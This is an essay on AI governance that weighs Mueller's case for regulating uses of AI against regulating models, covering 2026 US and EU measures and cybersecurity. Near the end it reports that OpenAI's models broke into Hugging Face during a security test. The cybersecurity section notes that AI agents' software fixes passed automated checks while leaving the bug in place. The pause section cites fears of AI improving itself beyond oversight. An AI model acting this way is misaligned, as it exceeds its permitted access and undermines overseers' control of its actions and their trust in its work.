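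Some supporters would build the system anyway. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to compute. According to Ansari, the design includes a worldwide chip registry and chips that stop at a fixed number of operations. It does not require control of all data or software, but it would put a global authority in charge of every advanced AI chip, and Mueller's worry about surveillance fully applies to it.

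### Anthropic asks for a pause

Anthropic proposed the pause in a blog post on 4 June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that it did so because it thought AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. The company did not offer to stop alone. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports its warning that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped.

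Anthropic accepted much of Mueller's description of the problem, and its answer was to research the systems that a credible pause would need. Mueller's institute replied that verification might be worth exploring but was not the main obstacle. The institute had once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and had learned that knowing what to build was easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

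One failed institution is weak evidence about the others, and verification matters more if the situation is an assurance game. But the reaction in Washington supports the institute's position. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Trump administration considers a global pause unacceptable and prefers bilateral partnerships to inclusive multilateral decisions on AI. A pause without the United States would leave out the country where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based.

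### Washington acts on two models

Two days before Anthropic's post, President Trump had signed an order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agencies use a classified test of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". They then ask the developer for up to 30 days to examine it before other trusted partners receive it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order explicitly says it does not impose mandatory licensing.

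The test is based on what a model can do, so it avoids the problem of compute thresholds going out of date. It also leaves nearly all computing alone. Mueller's institute did not welcome either feature. It objected to national security agencies reviewing any communication and information technology before release, and saw the militarisation of AI as the real risk.

Within days the government went well beyond voluntary review. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 forced Anthropic to withdraw both models on 12 June, and it restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Later in June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to pressure from the administration.

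These events are hard to reconcile with Mueller's claim about total control. A government used a legal power over a company in its jurisdiction to restrict two named models, which were among the most capable AI systems in the world. It did not need to take over the internet, the chip industry or anyone's data.

The details support his argument better. Americans lost access along with foreigners because Anthropic could not check nationality. To enforce such a rule precisely, a government would need identity checks on an online service, so a restriction on software would become a rule about networks and personal data. The order also did not bind foreign developers, and Stratfor warned that such restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

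Mueller came closest to being right when he warned in 2024 that centralised power could backfire on the people who asked for it. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and the government then blocked Anthropic's own. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary, and its writer suspects that the administration was continuing a feud over military uses of Claude. That motive is only a suspicion, but several sources complained that the rules were unclear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary licensing regime behind a voluntary order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it.

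The power can be too arbitrary even when it covers only two models. A published standard and a right of appeal would answer much of this criticism, and neither requires controlling more of the digital ecosystem.

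## Regulating uses instead of AI

Mueller argues that regulators should start with a harm instead of a technology. They would ask who could have prevented it and which institution already deals with those people, and would write a new rule only if existing rules fell short. His examples are face recognition, medicine and data scraping.

Mueller would regulate how the police use face recognition software. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing from a shop, after a program wrongly matched an old driving-licence photo of him to a blurry security camera image. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the department agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone because of a face match alone. A court dealt with the police, who were responsible for the arrest, without anyone having to define AI, and the rule would make just as much sense if a detective had matched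 the photos by eye.

In medicine, Mueller would rely on drug and device regulators and on doctors. The US Food and Drug Administration already reviews programs that read medical scans. The manufacturer states an intended use, such as flagging possible strokes, and the agency looks at the evidence for that use. A doctor who follows a bad suggestion can still face a malpractice claim.

This example is awkward for Mueller because FDA approval is a form of control in advance, which he dislikes. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project recalled that the US government had considered treating AI models much as the FDA treats medicines, and the project objected even to the milder voluntary review that the government chose. The two positions are still compatible, because a regulator can test a stroke detector against its stated purpose, while a general-purpose model has no such purpose to test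 against.

For data scraping, the existing law is copyright. A group of authors sued Anthropic over the books it had used for training. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the training was fair use, but that building a library out of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Anthropic is a developer, and it had copied the books before the model had any users, so Mueller's approach still applies to developers when they break an ordinary law.

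### Mueller's reasons and his allies

Mueller expects regulating uses to be more decentralised, which limits the damage from mistakes. If a medical regulator is too strict about software that reads scans, some patients are diagnosed late, but translators and programmers are unaffected. An error by a single AI authority would affect all of them.

Mueller also wants to protect the freedom to innovate and to speak. People use language models to write essays, jokes, political leaflets and code, so a government that decides which models may exist has some influence over what people can write with them. He doubts that any set of rules can prevent all harm in advance. Nobody in 1995 could have listed the ways people would misuse the web, and a regulator who insisted on such a list would have delayed the good uses too.

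Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican academic and former ICANN board member, took a similar position at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024. According to Digital Watch's *DC-CIV & DC-NN* (2024), he cautioned against regulating AI in general, suggested regulating specific applications instead, and wanted to separate the effects of human agency from the technology itself. On that reasoning, if a swindler uses a chatbot to write love letters to a pensioner, the law should deal with the swindler, as fraud law already does. CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* describes a related view, in which AI is to most people "but an application that runs on the Internet".

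The forum did not agree on this. Sandra Mahannan, a data analyst at the Unicorn Group of Companies, wanted regulation to focus on developers and models more than on users.

### When the fault is in the model

Mahannan's emphasis makes sense because a hospital, a bank and a school may all use products built on the same general-purpose model. If the developer has trained that model badly, each sector's regulator sees a fault in its own sector, but none has authority over the developer.

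Regulators have dealt with shared components before. When Takata's airbags began exploding and killing drivers, the American road-safety agency oversaw a recall of about 67 million of them from many makes of car. But all those airbags were in vehicles, so one agency was enough. No agency has the same authority over everything people build on a language model.

Economists who study liability often recommend placing a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 companies build on a flawed model. If each would have to spend $50,000 to work around the flaw, or $50 million in total, and the developer could fix it for $2 million, the duty should fall on the developer. In the Detroit case, it should fall on the police, who could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. To prevent the harm, the software company would have needed a program that never misreads a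 blurry image.

Mueller could answer that the market will get the flaw repaired, because if the 1,000 companies are liable for the harm, they should be willing to pay the developer up to $50 million to fix it. This works only if they know about the flaw and can bargain with their supplier. A small clinic that rents a model from one of the world's largest companies is unlikely to manage either.

The clinic also can't inspect or repair what it rents. Even the developers understand their models poorly, and Kerry and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell at what point between development and use a risk entered. Luca Belli, who co-moderated the 2024 forum session, thought due process rules out answering "we don't know how it works" when a system helps decide who gets a loan or whom the police arrest.

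A regulator of uses can answer Belli by forbidding banks and police forces to rely on systems they cannot explain. In other fields it can judge systems by their results. Doctors used general anaesthetics safely for generations without fully understanding how they work, because they had good evidence of what the drugs did to patients. But an AI company, unlike a drug company, can quietly change its product after it has been tested. If it replaces the model behind a service overnight, a clinic's test results no longer apply to the service it is using. Developers would at least have to tell customers about such changes, and that duty, though small, would fall on the makers of models.

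### Gaps and very large harms

Some uses of AI have no regulator. A therapist needs a licence, but a company that offers a chatbot as a friend generally does not. Consumer-protection law and negligence suits cover part of this gap, and legislators can fill the rest with a narrow law. California did so in October 2025, when it required operators of companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law is the kind of application-specific regulation Mueller recommends. It came after parents had publicly blamed chatbots for their children's suicides.

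That delay matters more as the possible harm grows. Lawsuits deter companies only up to the amount they can pay. If a company worth $1 billion sells a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $1 million. A purely self-interested owner would not spend $2 million to remove the risk, even though that would prevent $1 billion in expected damage.

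Mueller's best reply is that rules for particular uses need not wait for a disaster. For example, governments can require laboratories that synthesize DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and this rule works whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. The reply is strong when a harmful plan depends on a physical step that can be checked, but weaker when the whole attack takes place in software. It also requires someone to foresee the danger, and Mueller doubts that regulators can do that reliably.

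### The European Union does both

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI according to their risk and had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out, and they added one. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted with an argument very close to Mueller's. They said that the risk lies in the application of AI rather than in the technology, so developers of these models should follow codes of conduct. Their objection failed, and the final Act has rules for both uses and general-purpose models.

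| What the Act covers | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Scraping faces from the internet at random to build a recognition database | Nobody may do it |
| High-risk uses | Sorting job applications | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight |
| Uses that need disclosure | A customer-service chatbot | Tell people they are dealing with a machine |
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | Document it, inform businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy |
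| General-purpose models with systemic risk | A frontier model | Also test for and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |

The top three rows come closest to Mueller's view because they concern what someone does to somebody else, but they don't match it fully. The Act gives employers, border guards and examiners much the same duties because they all use AI, and it leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. It would not cover a hand-written formula that rejects every applicant over fifty, though age discrimination law would. Mueller would leave both that formula and AI hiring software to employment law.

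The rules in the last two rows conflict with Mueller's view. They apply to a developer because of what it has made, before anyone has done harm with it, and the systemic-risk duties begin with a presumption based on training compute. They also address the clinic's problem directly by entitling a business that builds on a model to information about the model's abilities and limits.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on new general-purpose models since August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine the makers of those models. The high-risk duties were due to start that month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone them. Under the proposal, they would start no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. CADE's *ICANN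 publishes updated guide to prepare the Internet community*, a news roundup from the summer of 2026, lists the omnibus as in force, with stronger oversight by the Commission's AI Office.

Under the Commission's proposed timetable, Europe is enforcing its rules on models in December 2026, while most of its rules on high-risk uses have not yet taken effect. Mueller would presumably have chosen the opposite order. Europe is starting with models partly because there are few developers of large models to supervise, whereas regulating high-risk uses is decentralised and requires technical standards and national authorities for many different businesses.

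### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the hardest case for a rule about uses, because defenders and attackers both start by searching a program for flaws, which defenders then repair and attackers use to break in. *The AI Security Landscape*, June 2026 testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the cyber abilities of general-purpose models "inherently dual-use". Criminal law can still distinguish attackers from defenders by whether the system's owner gave permission, but that does little to stop an attacker in a country that will not prosecute.

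In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave access to twelve partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

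Mueller's institute, the Internet Governance Project, analysed the project a week later in *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026). The post prints a prompt at the head of each main section, which suggests that a language model helped to draft it, but the approach is recognisably the institute's. It treats the model as a shock to the market for finding software flaws. Companies have long paid independent researchers "bug bounties" for reporting flaws, and the prices reflected how rare that skill was. A Mythos Preview scan of the whole of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

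If flaws are easy to find, the bottleneck is repairing them properly. The post cites tests by Team Atlanta, a research group that won a US government competition in automated security. The group gave AI agents 63 real software crashes to fix. The best agents correctly repaired about 71%, up from 52% a year earlier. But around a fifth of the best agent's repairs were wrong even though they passed every automated check. Some, for example, enlarged a block of memory to stop it overflowing but left the arithmetic mistake that caused the overflow. People who knew the software had to catch these errors. At the time of the post, the makers of the affected software had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

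This analysis makes Mueller's approach concrete in a difficult field. The harm is a break-in through a known flaw, the people who can prevent it are the software's maintainers, and the useful policy is to pay for and organise repairs. Other specialists agree with much of this. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, ran an article in August 2026 arguing that AI leaves less room to ignore cybersecurity but otherwise presents "the same policy challenge as before". The institute has since published another post on the subject, the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace: Cybersecurity and Frontier AI*.

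Glasswing, however, protected people by restricting a general-purpose model before release, and the Internet Governance Project accepted that this made sense for the moment. Mueller can fairly say that a company limiting its own product is different from a government licensing it. But the defenders got their head start from control over the model, and no rule about a particular use would have given it to them.

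The institute also saw drawbacks in Anthropic finding the flaws, managing their disclosure and deciding who may use the model, three jobs that separate parties do in the bounty market. Existing law may help here. Madhavi Singh warns in ProMarket that the consortium could breach antitrust law, and she wants regulators to make sure it does not become a front for a cartel.

How much time the restriction gained is uncertain. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to eighteen months, between October 2026 and October 2027. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments put China either at that level already or slightly less than a year away. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, thinks government restrictions are worse than useless. After the export controls of June 2026, she argued that cutting off Anthropic's models hurt defenders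 and did nothing to impede attackers.

Moussouris's argument is strongest once attackers have equivalent models. Before then, a few months' delay can matter a lot to a hospital with old software. A survey of researchers and practitioners in *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) found that most expected AI to keep favouring attackers, by a shrinking margin. Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could now go out of date in months. If they are right, the transition is the dangerous period, and a policy of repairing software also needs a way to slow attackers during the repairs.

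OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, would put security duties on developers, the companies that host models, the businesses that build on them, and users. OpenAI has an interest in sharing the burden so widely, but the list does match how the risk is spread. The company cites a break-in at Hugging Face by its own models during a security test. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and no customer had misused anything. A rule on how to isolate such tests would be specific enough to satisfy Mueller, and it would apply mostly to the companies that build frontier models.
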